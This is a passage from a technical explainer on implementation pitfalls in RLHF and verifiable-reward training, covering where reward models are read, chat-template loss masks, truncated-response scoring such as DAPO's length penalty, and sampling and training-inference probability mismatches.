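Giving padding and EOS the same ID can also change where the program reads the reward. Huang and colleagues' code finds the first padding token and reads the reward one position before it. If the IDs match, the code finds the EOS token instead and reads the reward at the last word or punctuation mark. For the summary that ends "leave me alone?", it reads the question mark's untrained output, 0.24.

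The error could have been much larger. The correct value is 0.65, but most other positions printed for this summary have values between −4 and −7, and Huang and colleagues found almost only negative values away from the EOS token for every policy and reward model they examined. When the index is one position too early, the score depends on whatever value the network outputs at the response's last word, so the policy learns partly from noise.

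vwxyzjn's script shows two further details of this search. It looks only at the response, because a left-padded prompt begins with padding. If it searched the whole row, it would find padding at index 0 and step back to −1, which Python interprets as the last position in the row. The program would then read a score from the wrong end without an error. The second detail concerns a response with no padding after it. The script then reads the last position, which is correct if the EOS token falls exactly there. If the policy reached the limit without an EOS token, the score is one of the untrained ones.

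Published descriptions of OpenAI's 2020 summarization code disagree about where it reads the score. In 2023, Huang and colleagues wrote that it reads the score just before the EOS token, but their 2024 paper says it reads the score at the EOS token. The later description fits better with their account of the padding, in which the code keeps the first EOS token and fills only the positions after it, so the token just before the padding is EOS. The earlier description would be right only if padding replaced the EOS token or shared its ID.

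The correct position for reading the score depends on how the reward model was trained. OpenAI's 2019 code always read it at the last of 88 positions (64 for the prompt and 24 for the response), whatever token was there. This worked because training and scoring used the same position. According to Andrej Karpathy, whom Huang and colleagues cite, OpenAI's newer systems read the score at a special reward token. A developer who uses someone else's reward model has to find out which position its training used.

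Truncation can also interfere with scoring in reward models that need an added EOS token, according to Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*. If the code appends EOS and then truncates the sequence to its maximum length, long responses lose the token the score should come from.

A simple test is to score the human-written summaries with the code that PPO will use. Huang and colleagues shift each reward model's output so that these summaries average zero. If the average is strongly negative, the code is probably reading the reward from the wrong token position.

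### Chat templates and masks over several turns

Chat models use a chat template, a small program stored with the tokenizer that turns a list of messages into one text, with markers showing who wrote each part. In multi-turn conversations, the policy's messages alternate with those of a user or a tool, and the loss should cover only what the policy wrote. Most reports of template faults from 2025 and 2026 concern tool-calling agents, which developers usually train with verifiable rewards. But the faults occur before the reward is computed, so they apply equally to multi-turn RLHF.

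Libraries can produce the mask automatically if the template marks where the assistant's text begins and ends, but jybsuper found in 2025 that very few templates did. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5's template lacks these marks. During supervised fine-tuning, some versions of the training library therefore stop with an error, while others return a mask of zeros and train on no tokens. Verma recommends adding the marks to the template and checking that the mask's sum is above zero.

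A mask can also shift when the program saves a conversation as messages and later rebuilds the text for training. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3. The model stops generating at its end-of-turn token, but the chat template adds a newline after it, so the rebuilt text contains a token that the model never sampled.

Suppose the prompt has 10 tokens, the policy's first turn has 5, the tool's reply has 6 including its markers, and the policy's second turn has 4. The policy wrote positions 11–15 and 22–25. In the rebuilt text, the newline takes position 16 and the second turn moves to 23–26. A mask that still uses the original positions trains the policy on a marker at position 22. It also leaves out position 26, which holds the end-of-turn token, so the policy again gets no training on when to stop.

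Converting each message separately causes other differences. When jybsuper passed a lone user message to Qwen2.5's template, the template added a default system message that introduces the model as Qwen. The tokenizer can also merge two neighboring newlines into one token when it processes the whole text but not when it processes the pieces separately.

verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* describes a way around this. The program applies the template with and without the newest message and converts only the added text. This failed for QwQ-32B, because its template deletes the reasoning from an assistant message once another message follows. The conversation becomes shorter at an earlier point, so the program starts reading the added text too far along. In jybsuper's example, the deleted reasoning is longer than the new message, "Thank you!", so the program would find no added text at all.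 jybsuper's solution compares the new message against a fixed two-message conversation instead of the real one.

### Keeping the sampled tokens

The rebuilt text can be identical to the original but have different tokens. LMSYS explains that a policy can write "Hello" as the two tokens "Hel" and "lo", but a tokenizer that reads the finished word may return a single token. The update would then adjust the probability of a token the policy never chose. Parsing a tool call can also change the text itself. Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026) describes a policy that wrote "false", which the program stored as a Python value and later printed as "False".

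These faults can cause occasional spikes in the loss and eventually an error about mismatched array sizes, according to Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026). They occur in more than one developer's setup. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) cites a tokenization mismatch in verl that several users reproduced independently. But LMSYS, Hugging Face and Prime Intellect demonstrate the faults with example sequences rather than paired training runs, so they don't show how much a given fault changes the final model.

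All three recommend storing the token IDs that the policy sampled and never retokenizing the text to recover them. The program can then extend the mask as each piece arrives, with ones for the policy's tokens and zeros for everything else. The generation software must return the sampled IDs, and vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option that returns exactly those IDs along with the text.

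The program still has to convert each tool reply into tokens, and advice differs on how to do this. Hugging Face applies the template to a dummy conversation with and without the reply and keeps the extra tokens. This works only if adding a reply leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, which was true of 18 of the 19 model families it tested. The exception was Qwen3, whose template adds an empty reasoning block to the last assistant message and removes it when a reply follows. A one-line change to the template fixes this.

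Prime Intellect wrote separate code for each model family because a similar method it had used sometimes raised errors and sometimes silently produced the wrong tokens. Hugging Face's test uses a single short conversation, so passing the test doesn't rule out failures in conversations with a different structure.

The test also can't detect the missing newline, because it compares two outputs of the template with each other and not with what the policy sampled. In Hugging Face's Qwen2.5 example, the policy's turn stops at the end-of-turn token and the tool's reply starts right after it, without the newline that LMSYS inserts there. Omitting the newline is less serious than rebuilding the history, because generation and training still use the same tokens, but the model reads a slightly different format from the one it learned.

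Some tokens have to enter the history even though the policy didn't generate them. If a turn reaches the length limit, Prime Intellect adds the missing end-of-turn token and excludes it from the loss. GLM-4.7 ends its turn by sampling the marker that opens the next speaker's turn. If it samples the user marker but a tool replies, LMSYS replaces the marker and masks that position.

Storing the IDs doesn't help when the program deliberately changes the history. The standard templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete all reasoning before the latest user message. Some agent programs send terminal output as user messages, so the policy loses its earlier reasoning mid-task. If training then uses the full history, it computes the probabilities of later tokens in a context the policy didn't have when it generated them.

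Hugging Face handles this by treating everything up to the last change as prompt and training only on what follows, which may be a few hundred tokens out of tens of thousands. Prime Intellect starts a new training sample at each break. A five-turn conversation with a break at every turn becomes five samples of one to five turns, which take 15 turns of computation instead of 5. By default, verl keeps the reasoning during both generation and training. The resulting model may still be used with the standard template after release, and jybsuper suggests that a weaker model could then plan three tool calls in its reasoning, lose track, and make only two.

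## Response limits and the scoring of unfinished responses

Some responses reach the length limit before the policy produces an EOS token. The program has to give these unfinished responses a score or leave them out, and this choice affects whether the policy learns to stop.

### What goes wrong at the limit

The reward model's score is valid only at an EOS token. An overlong response has no EOS token, but the reward model still returns a number. Huang and colleagues give an example from a pretrained model that was not fine-tuned on summaries. Its response to a Reddit post breaks off at "You're in a", and the reward model gives it −6.72. This low score isn't a measure of the text's quality, because the reward model wasn't trained to score responses at a position without an EOS token.

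With a verifiable reward, the checker looks for a final answer, and a response cut off at the length limit usually doesn't contain one. If the limit is 8,192 tokens, sound reasoning that needs 9,000 therefore gets the same reward as an incorrect response.

Unfinished responses can also be wrongly rewarded. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) found that weaker models sometimes gave the correct answer and then kept writing aimlessly until the limit. The rule-based checker detected the answer and gave full reward, so training reinforced the failure to stop. Requiring an EOS token before giving credit can prevent this.

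A program should identify unfinished responses by checking for a stop token rather than for padding. PyTorch's *torchtune.rlhf.truncate_sequence_at_first_stop_token* documents a function that replaces everything after the first stop token with padding and marks the positions it replaced. In its example, the stop tokens are 2 and 869. The row 13, 30, 2 ends with a stop token, while 13, 30, 5 has none. Neither row has anything to replace, so both get the same marks. A program that treats missing padding as the sign of an unfinished response would wrongly penalize the first row.

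### A fixed low score

The oldest remedy replaces the score of an unfinished response with a constant $c$:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if the response ends properly} \\ c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

OpenAI's 2019 work on story continuations used $c=-1$ and defined a proper ending by a period. The policy always wrote 24 tokens. The program looked for the first period at or after token 16, replaced everything after it with padding, and ran the reward model on the result:

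$$\tau = \min\{t \ge 16 : y_t = \text{"."}\}, \qquad R = \begin{cases} r_\phi(x, y_{1:\tau}) & \text{if } \tau \le 24 \\ -1 & \text{if there is no such period} \end{cases}$$

A continuation with periods at tokens 12 and 20 therefore ends at token 20, and one with a period only at token 12 scores −1. Ziegler and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation of the end of a sentence and used it to make the labelers' comparisons easier. According to Huang and colleagues, the code sent labelers only continuations that passed the test.

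The "EOS trick" applies the same idea to summaries. A summary gets the reward model's score if it has an EOS token within the limit, and −1 otherwise. Huang and colleagues used this trick in their reproduction after noticing that OpenAI's released 2020 model always ended its summaries with an EOS token in fewer than 48 tokens. They suspect that OpenAI also used −1 in that work.

Their two accounts differ on how OpenAI's 2020 code generated these summaries. According to the 2023 account, which cites a file of helper functions, sampling stops at the EOS token. According to the 2024 paper, which cites the policy's own code, the program always samples 48 tokens and then pads after the first EOS token. The policy's code is closer to the sampling step, but the question remains open. The score is the same either way, as long as the program discards everything after the first EOS token. But continuing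 to sample wastes computation and uses up random numbers, so the two versions wouldn't produce identical runs from the same seed.

### When −1 rewards not stopping

A fixed score deters the policy from running on only if finished responses score higher. Huang and colleagues' example table includes a case where they don't. For the same Reddit post, their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave these scores:

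| Response | Ends with EOS | Score | Score after the EOS trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy after PPO | yes | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| Human-written summary | yes | −1.66 | −1.66 |
| Fine-tuned model, before PPO | yes | −3.42 | −3.42 |
| Pretrained model | no | −6.72 | −1.00 |

Suppose that, at the start of PPO, the policy finishes its response to this prompt half the time. Finished responses earn −3.42 and unfinished ones earn −1, so the average is −2.21. Relative to that average, finishing has an advantage of −1.21 and running on has an advantage of +1.21, so the update would make the EOS token less likely. If finished responses later earn 2.87, the average rises to 0.94, and finishing has an advantage of +1.94.

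The example covers one prompt and a fine-tuned model with only one billion parameters, so it doesn't show that any real training run moved in the wrong direction. Huang and colleagues report that their trained models always learned to end their summaries. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught the policy to produce EOS tokens, and a policy can also escape the problem by writing better summaries.

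Finished summaries probably often score low too, though. Human-written summaries score zero on average, and if their scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation close to the comparison data's 1.9, about 30% of them fall below −1.

Huang and colleagues weakened the penalty by copying the −1 from OpenAI's 2019 program, which scaled rewards differently. OpenAI normalized its reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the starting language model, so −1 was one standard deviation below the average sample. Huang and colleagues shifted the mean but did not rescale the variance, and their −1 is only about half a standard deviation below the average human-written summary.

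TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning, now subtracts a penalty from an unfinished response's score instead of replacing the score. Hugging Face's documentation page *PPO Trainer* recommends this option and uses a penalty of 1 in its summarization run. With that penalty, the pretrained model's response would score −7.72 instead of −1. Subtraction usually deters unfinished responses more strongly, because the reward model's outputs at tokens other than EOS are mostly negative. But it also adds noise, because the reward still includes a score from a token where the reward model wasn't trained. An earlier version of TRL replaced the score, so a reader can't tell from the phrase "EOS trick" which rule a run used.

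In Hugging Face's run, GPT-4o mini preferred the trained policy's summaries 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the fine-tuned model. Hugging Face did not report a matching run without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown. Developers who replace the score can score a few hundred finished responses from the starting policy and set $c$ below nearly all of those scores.

### Leaving overlong responses out

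With verifiable rewards, the usual worry is that a low score for an unfinished response punishes sound reasoning. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried removing overlong responses from the loss, which they call overlong filtering. They trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems with integer answers, giving +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. They report that filtering made training much more stable and improved accuracy.

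Removing an overlong response from the loss can mean two things in a group-based method like GRPO. Suppose three of four responses are correct, each with a reward of 1, and the fourth is overlong, with a reward of −1. If the program uses all four rewards to compute the advantages and then masks the overlong response, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.58, so the update makes all three more likely and still favors finished responses indirectly. If the program drops the overlong response before computing the mean, the remaining rewards are equal and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *DAPO* specifies only that filtering masks the loss.

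The blogger kalomaze argues against filtering out truncated responses in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, because it makes training differ systematically from use. Users don't discard responses that run on without stopping, but filtered training uses only those that stopped, so it puts no direct pressure on the policy to avoid overlong ones. TRL's option for excluding truncated responses is off by default, although TRL's *GRPO Trainer* recommends it for stability, especially with long reasoning.

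### A penalty that grows toward the limit

Yu and colleagues also proposed a graded length penalty, which they add to the reward for correctness:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[2pt] -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

Here $|y|$ is the response length, $L_{\max}$ is 20,480 tokens, and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the 4,096-token stretch over which the penalty grows. A correct response of 16,000 tokens keeps its full reward of 1. At 18,432 tokens, halfway through the stretch, it gets 0.5, and at 20,480 it gets 0. A wrong response gets −1 if it is short and −2 if it reaches the limit, so every correct response still scores higher than every wrong one. The formula's last case never applies in these runs because generation stops at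 20,480 tokens.

The paper calls 16,384 tokens the "expected maximum length", which a programmer could easily enter as $L_{\max}$ by mistake. The penalty would then start at 12,288 tokens, and a correct 15,000-token response would get 0.34 instead of 1. The open-source code, shown on the page verl's *Recipe* for DAPO, starts the penalty at the expected length. It divides the number of tokens beyond that length by the length of the interval over which the penalty grows. It also multiplies the result by a penalty factor that the published formula lacks, so a reader needs that value too.

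*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes DAPO's penalty as having an adjustable slope and a floor that keeps the reward above zero. In DAPO's formula, $L_{\text{cache}}$ determines the slope, and a correct response at the limit gets a reward of zero. Someone who implemented the later description would therefore train on a different reward from DAPO's.

### What DAPO's ablation shows

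Yu and colleagues began with a GRPO run that reached 30% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, while DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same pretrained model. They then added components one at a time. Besides the two length measures and token averaging, these were:

- **Clip-Higher**, which raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012 before the clip removes its gradient. This helps the policy keep trying unlikely tokens.
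- **Dynamic sampling**, which discards prompts whose 16 responses are all correct or all wrong, and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

The developers of verl, the library used in these experiments, later published three reproduction runs. Each row below adds one component to the row above it, and the figures are accuracy on AIME 2024.

| Components | Yu and colleagues | verl |
|---|---|---|
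| GRPO | 30% | – |
| + overlong filtering | 36% | not used |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% | – |
| + graded length penalty | 41% | 44% |
| + token averaging | 42% | 50% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% | 52% |

By the paper's figures, the two length measures add nine of the 20 points. But each gain depends on which changes were already in place, and the table doesn't show how much filtering would add to the finished system. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but doesn't measure variation between training runs.

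The gains from individual techniques differed in verl's reproduction. Token averaging adds one point in the paper and six in verl's runs, while dynamic sampling adds eight in the paper and two in verl's. Both sets of runs end near 50%, so the full recipe's result looks more reliable than the gain attributed to any one part. The comparison isn't exact, because verl's runs leave out overlong filtering.

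That omission also makes the paper's table harder to interpret, because the table suggests that the final system included filtering. According to verl, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without filtering because it overlaps with the graded penalty. If the program masks every overlong response, the penalty can directly affect only finished responses between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens.

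### How the limit changes the effect of filtering

Liu and colleagues tested common techniques for training on verifiable rewards by changing one at a time within a single framework, Alibaba's ROLL. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a pretrained version and an "aligned" version that had already been trained further. The baseline used PPO's clipped loss without a value model, sampled eight responses to each of 128 prompts, and limited each response to 8,192 tokens. They prepared training sets of 5,000 problems at three levels of difficulty and measured accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

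The experiments on overlong filtering used only the two 8-billion-parameter models and compared response limits of about 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens. Filtering helped substantially at 8,000 tokens but much less at 20,000. The researchers conclude that it suits tasks with short or medium-length reasoning and does little for very long reasoning.

A possible explanation is that the two limits cut off different kinds of responses. At 20,000 tokens, many overlong responses were repeating themselves or otherwise failing to stop, so masking them mostly removed text that deserved a low reward. At 8,000, more of them contained useful reasoning that needed more room, and masking protected it from a false penalty.

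Filtered runs produced longer responses than unfiltered ones with the 20,000-token limit, as kalomaze's argument would predict, but shorter ones with the 8,000-token limit. Removing the direct penalty therefore doesn't always make responses longer. One possible reason is that filtered runs reward only responses that finish within the limit, which strongly favors short responses when the limit is low.

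Liu and colleagues also measured the share of overlong responses that were stuck in repetition. They searched backward from the cutoff for repeated text and counted a response if the repetition exceeded a threshold. In the aligned model, this share rose during training without filtering but fell and stayed low with filtering. They suggest that the policy had learned to distinguish finished responses from truncated ones. Confirming this would require another measurement, because removing false penalties could instead have preserved the aligned model's existing ability to stop.

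The evidence comes from one model family, and the shaded bands around the accuracy curves show fluctuation within a run rather than differences between seeds. The large effect at 8,000 tokens is therefore more convincing than small differences at higher limits.

### Cutting responses that are long for their prompt

A limit that suits hard problems lets responses to easy ones grow far longer than necessary. *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked prompts that a model solved in every attempt at the start of training with a verifiable reward. GRPO gives zero advantage to a group of responses that are all correct, yet responses to these prompts became longer. Words like "however" and "wait", which often begin another round of checking, became more frequent on both easy and hard problems. Wu and colleagues infer that the policy learned this habit on hard problems and carried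 it over to easy ones.

DAPO's graded penalty can't correct this directly when dynamic sampling is on, because dynamic sampling discards prompts whose responses are all correct. The method of Wu and colleagues, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, acts only on those prompts. After sampling, it computes a cutoff from the lengths in the group:

$$T = \lfloor \mu_L + \alpha\,\sigma_L \rfloor$$

Here $\mu_L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of the response lengths, and $\alpha$ is 3. The program shortens any response that exceeds $T$ by at least 32 tokens, then rechecks its answer. A response whose answer appeared only at the end now counts as wrong.

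Suppose 31 of 32 correct responses have 1,000 tokens and one has 5,000. The mean is 1,125 and the standard deviation is 696, so the program cuts the long response three standard deviations above the mean, at 3,212 tokens. If the cut removes its answer, its advantage becomes −5.57, while the others get +0.18. Such a large negative advantage helps explain why changing only about 0.5% of responses made the policy's choices much less varied. Wu and colleagues added a KL penalty on the tokens most responsible for such abrupt changes.

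The group size determines which values of $\alpha$ can have any effect. In a group of $G$ responses, no length can lie more than $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations above the mean. With 32 responses the maximum is 5.57, but with eight it is 2.65. A developer who kept $\alpha=3$ and sampled eight responses per prompt, as Liu and colleagues did, would never cut any responses, and the program would give no error.

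Wu and colleagues tested the method on three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 and average response length in tokens, for training limits of about 8,000 and 4,000 tokens.

| Parameters | Original | 8,000-token limit | 4,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.0%, 15,498 | 52.2%, 5,151 | 43.1%, 3,342 |
| 7 billion | 55.1%, 13,088 | 62.6%, 4,903 | 54.8%, 2,958 |
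| 32 billion | 72.4%, 10,299 | 73.2%, 4,151 | 65.3%, 2,622 |

All three models wrote much shorter responses with the higher limit and none lost accuracy, but the largest model lost seven points with the lower limit. The outlier rule can't fully explain the shorter responses, because the original models all averaged more than 8,000 tokens on these problems. A policy that starts at that length loses many rewards to the fixed limit alone, which also pushes it toward shorter responses. Wu and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens during evaluation, so the accuracy figures mostly don't penalize long answers a second time.

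To apply this rule to RLHF, a developer would also have to decide when a response is good enough for its extra length to count as waste, because learned scores don't show whether every response in a group is correct.

### Signs in the training logs

The most direct sign of unfinished responses is the share without an EOS token. Hugging Face's PPO trainer logs the number of EOS tokens, which can indicate how many responses are complete. But a response may contain several EOS tokens if the program samples past the first, so counting responses with at least one is safer.

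A high share of overlong responses from the first step suggests that the limit is too low or that supervised fine-tuning had a fault, such as a mask that hides the EOS token. If the share climbs later and the overlong responses repeat themselves, the policy is probably losing the ability to stop, and a higher limit would only allow more repetition. If they contain new reasoning up to the cutoff, a higher limit may help. Overlong filtering can keep either problem from showing up in the loss, so the program should compute these figures before it applies the filter's mask.

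Average response length is hard to interpret on its own. Yu and colleagues found that it could level off or fall for long periods in a healthy run, and they judge it together with validation accuracy. They also track entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's token choices are, because very high entropy often accompanies gibberish and repetition. Length can also rise because of how the program averages the loss.

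The average reward can rise even as more responses go unfinished. If finished summaries average −3 and unfinished ones get a fixed −1, every additional unfinished summary raises the average. Researchers can detect this by logging the reward model's scores for finished responses separately.

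## Sampling settings and matching log-probabilities

PPO and GRPO learn from tokens that the policy sampled, and their equations hold only if the log-probabilities in the loss describe the distribution those tokens came from. This can fail even when a program keeps every sampled token and masks the right positions. The generation software may reshape the distribution before sampling from it, or the training software may compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

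Whether anyone notices a mismatch depends on where the program gets the log-probabilities under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which it uses to compute the denominator of the probability ratio. With recomputation, the training software evaluates the sampled tokens again before the first update. With bypass, the program uses the values that the generation software recorded while sampling.

### Temperature

Sampling at temperature $\tau$ draws token $v$ with probability

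$$q(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w/\tau}}$$

where $z_v$ is the token's logit. The training code has to divide the logits by the same $\tau$ before it computes log-probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens with logits 2 and 0, and the program samples at 0.7 but scores at 1.

| | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when sampling, at 0.7 | 0.946 | 0.054 |
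| Probability in the loss, at 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Ratio before any update | 0.93 | 2.2 |

With bypass, the second token starts far outside a clip range of 0.2. The clip removes the token's gradient if its advantage is positive, but if the advantage is negative, the gradient stays and is multiplied by 2.2. The first update can therefore lower this rare token's probability but not raise it.

With recomputation at temperature 1, both sides of the ratio use 0.119, so the ratio is 1, which hides the fault, but the update is still biased. Raising the log-probability of the first token widens the gap between the logits with a gradient of 0.119, and raising that of the second narrows it with a gradient of 0.881. If the tokens came from the temperature-1 distribution, these gradients would average to zero. Sampling at 0.7 produces the first token too often, so the average is $0.946 \times 0.119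 - 0.054 \times 0.881 = 0.065$. The update would thus make the policy more certain when both tokens have an advantage of 1, and less certain when both are equally bad.

In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) call this kind of bias "drift" and blame it for most of the instability that arises when sampling and training probabilities differ. Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't remove drift. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out that advantages average zero over a whole group, but not at each position. The expected advantage is positive partway through a correct answer and negative after a mistake.

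The KL penalty is also wrong if the code divides the policy's logits by 0.7 but not the reference model's. In the example, two identical models would then appear to differ by 0.025 per token, or 1.3 over a 53-token summary. This version of the fault is easy to catch because the logged KL should start at zero.

OpenAI's 2019 code divides the logits by the sampling temperature before computing log-probabilities. In 2023, Huang and colleagues left out this division while training against a learned reward model. The KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated. They describe the test as informal, and it doesn't show whether the ratio, the drift or the KL penalty was responsible.

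Some trainers still ignore the sampling temperature when they compute log-probabilities. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026), which concerns training on verifiable rewards, surveyed 19 trainers in 18 frameworks. Alibaba's ROLL, for instance, samples at temperature 0.95 by default but doesn't divide the logits by it in training.

### Top-p and top-k

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Both set the probabilities of the removed tokens to zero and rescale the remaining ones to sum to 1. By default, the training code still gives the removed tokens some probability.

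If three tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the first two and draws them with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. The training code computes their probabilities as 0.60 and 0.36, so both ratios are 0.96, well inside the clip range. The third token is never sampled, but the update still lowers its logit when the sampled tokens have positive advantages and raises it when their advantages are negative.

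Correcting for the ratio barely helps, because reweighting the first two tokens cannot replace samples of the third. Multiplying each gradient by 0.96 leaves 96% of the drift. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* reports experiments in which importance ratios and clipping left 98% of the drift after one update and amplified it sevenfold over four updates. The paper also cites 300-step runs by TRL's contributors with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 512, the policy's entropy ended at 3.63, even though the program already used ratios against the truncated distribution. Entropy ended at 0.69 with top-p off and at 0.54 when the training code rescaled its probabilities to match. Each setting had only one run, but a gap this large is unlikely to be seed noise.

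The remedy is to store which tokens survived at each position and apply the same mask in training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) writes it as

$$\tilde z_v = \begin{cases} z_v & v \in \mathcal{K}_t \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \text{softmax}(\tilde z)_v$$

where $\mathcal{K}_t$ is the set of tokens kept at position $t$. In the example, the training code now gives 0.625 and 0.375, and both ratios are 1. The program has to store the set because recomputing it after an update can change it. If the probabilities move to 0.58, 0.36 and 0.06, the first two add up to only 0.94, and top-p would keep all three.

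*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) calls this method Keep Sampling Mask. DeepSeek truncated sampling to keep extremely unlikely tokens out of the training data. It reports that top-p sampling with the mask kept the model's language consistent, but gives no figures for the mask's effect. The run combined rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks with a generative reward model for general tasks, so the mask has been used beyond training with purely verifiable rewards.

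Most developers can avoid the problem by turning truncation off, as OpenAI did in 2019 and *Stale but Stable* does in its experiments. Setting top-k to 0 disables it in the code of Huang and colleagues, while *Stale but Stable* uses −1. A program can also inherit truncation from generation settings saved with the model, so printing the settings in force is safer than trusting those in the training script. In the 2026 survey, 55 trainers, engines and recipes disclose their training sampler, and seven of them train with an uncorrected mismatch.

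### Dropout

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training, so two passes over the same text with the same weights give different log-probabilities. If "GF" gets a probability of 0.30 in the pass that computes the old log-probability and 0.27 in the pass that computes the loss, its ratio is 0.9 before any update. Some tokens may start outside the clip range.

Noise in the log-probabilities also distorts the KL estimate. Suppose dropout shifts the policy's log-probability up or down by 0.1, with equal probability, relative to an identical reference model. The plain log ratio averages zero, but GRPO's estimate $u - \log u - 1$ can't be negative and averages 0.005 per token. The KL penalty is then positive even though the two models are identical.

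Huang and colleagues disabled dropout in PPO for these reasons, as Ziegler and colleagues had done. For consistency, they also disabled it in supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training. Fixing the random seed of each pass isn't equivalent. As *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) notes, one pass with dropout evaluates one random version of the policy, and computing the full policy's probability would require averaging over many versions.

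### Where training-inference mismatch comes from

Most large runs generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and train with different software. Even with the right temperature, no truncation and no dropout, the two can compute different probabilities for the same token under the same weights. This difference is called training-inference mismatch. Except where noted, the experiments in the rest of this section use verifiable rewards, mostly on mathematics.

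Rounding is one reason generation and training software can compute different log-probabilities for the same token. BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for training, has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. A program that adds 0.003 to 1 twice gets 1 both times, while a program that adds the two small numbers first gets 1.0078. Generation and training software use different kernels (the low-level routines that run on the GPU), which add numbers in different orders. Even a single kernel may change its order with the batch size.

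Such differences are usually tiny. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 0.0008 nats (the unit of natural-log probability) per token for unmodified vLLM in BF16. But a few tokens differ much more. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found log-probability differences near 1.0, meaning the probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7. In one response from Qwen3-8B, the generation software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software gave a higher probability to a colon and a new paragraph.

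Mixture-of-experts models add another source of mismatch. A router in each layer sends every token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and a small rounding difference can change which ones it picks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that large disagreements between the two programs became more common as they chose different experts in more layers. An ordinary model tested for comparison had no tail of large disagreements.

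Developers also accept a wider gap when they generate in FP8, an 8-bit format that saves memory and time. The FP8 sampler of Li and colleagues differed from training by about 0.02 nats per token, roughly 25 times the BF16 figure above. The router's format is especially important in mixture-of-experts models. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the mismatch by keeping the router in BF16 while the rest of the model generated in FP8. Raising the router to 32 bits reduced the mismatch only slightly further.

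### Correction weights

A common correction multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of the two probabilities under the old weights:

$$k_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{gen}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This is importance sampling, which gives a weight below 1 to tokens that the generation software produces too often and above 1 to tokens that it produces too rarely. The program also needs PPO's usual ratio $\rho_t$, which compares the current policy with the old one inside the training software, so it has to keep the recorded, recomputed and current log-probabilities of each token.

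The exact weight can become very large when the two programs disagree sharply, so developers limit it:

$$\text{truncated: } \min(k_t, C) \qquad\qquad \text{masked: } k_t\,\mathbf{1}[\alpha \le k_t \le \beta]$$

With $C=2$, truncation turns a weight of 5 into 2, while a mask with $\beta=2$ drops the token from the loss. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a released model trained with masked weights. Its developers also discarded a whole response if any token's ratio fell below $10^{-5}$, meaning the training software assigned a near-zero probability to a token that had been sampled.

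Both forms also exist for whole responses, using the product of the token ratios, which grows quickly with length. If every token had a ratio of 1.001, a 53-token summary would have a weight of 1.05 and an 8,000-token solution about 3,000. Real errors partly cancel, but this growth helps explain why the problem became prominent with long reasoning.

A fixed cap treats confident and uncertain tokens differently. Yu, Zhao and colleagues show that

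$$k_t = p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}$$

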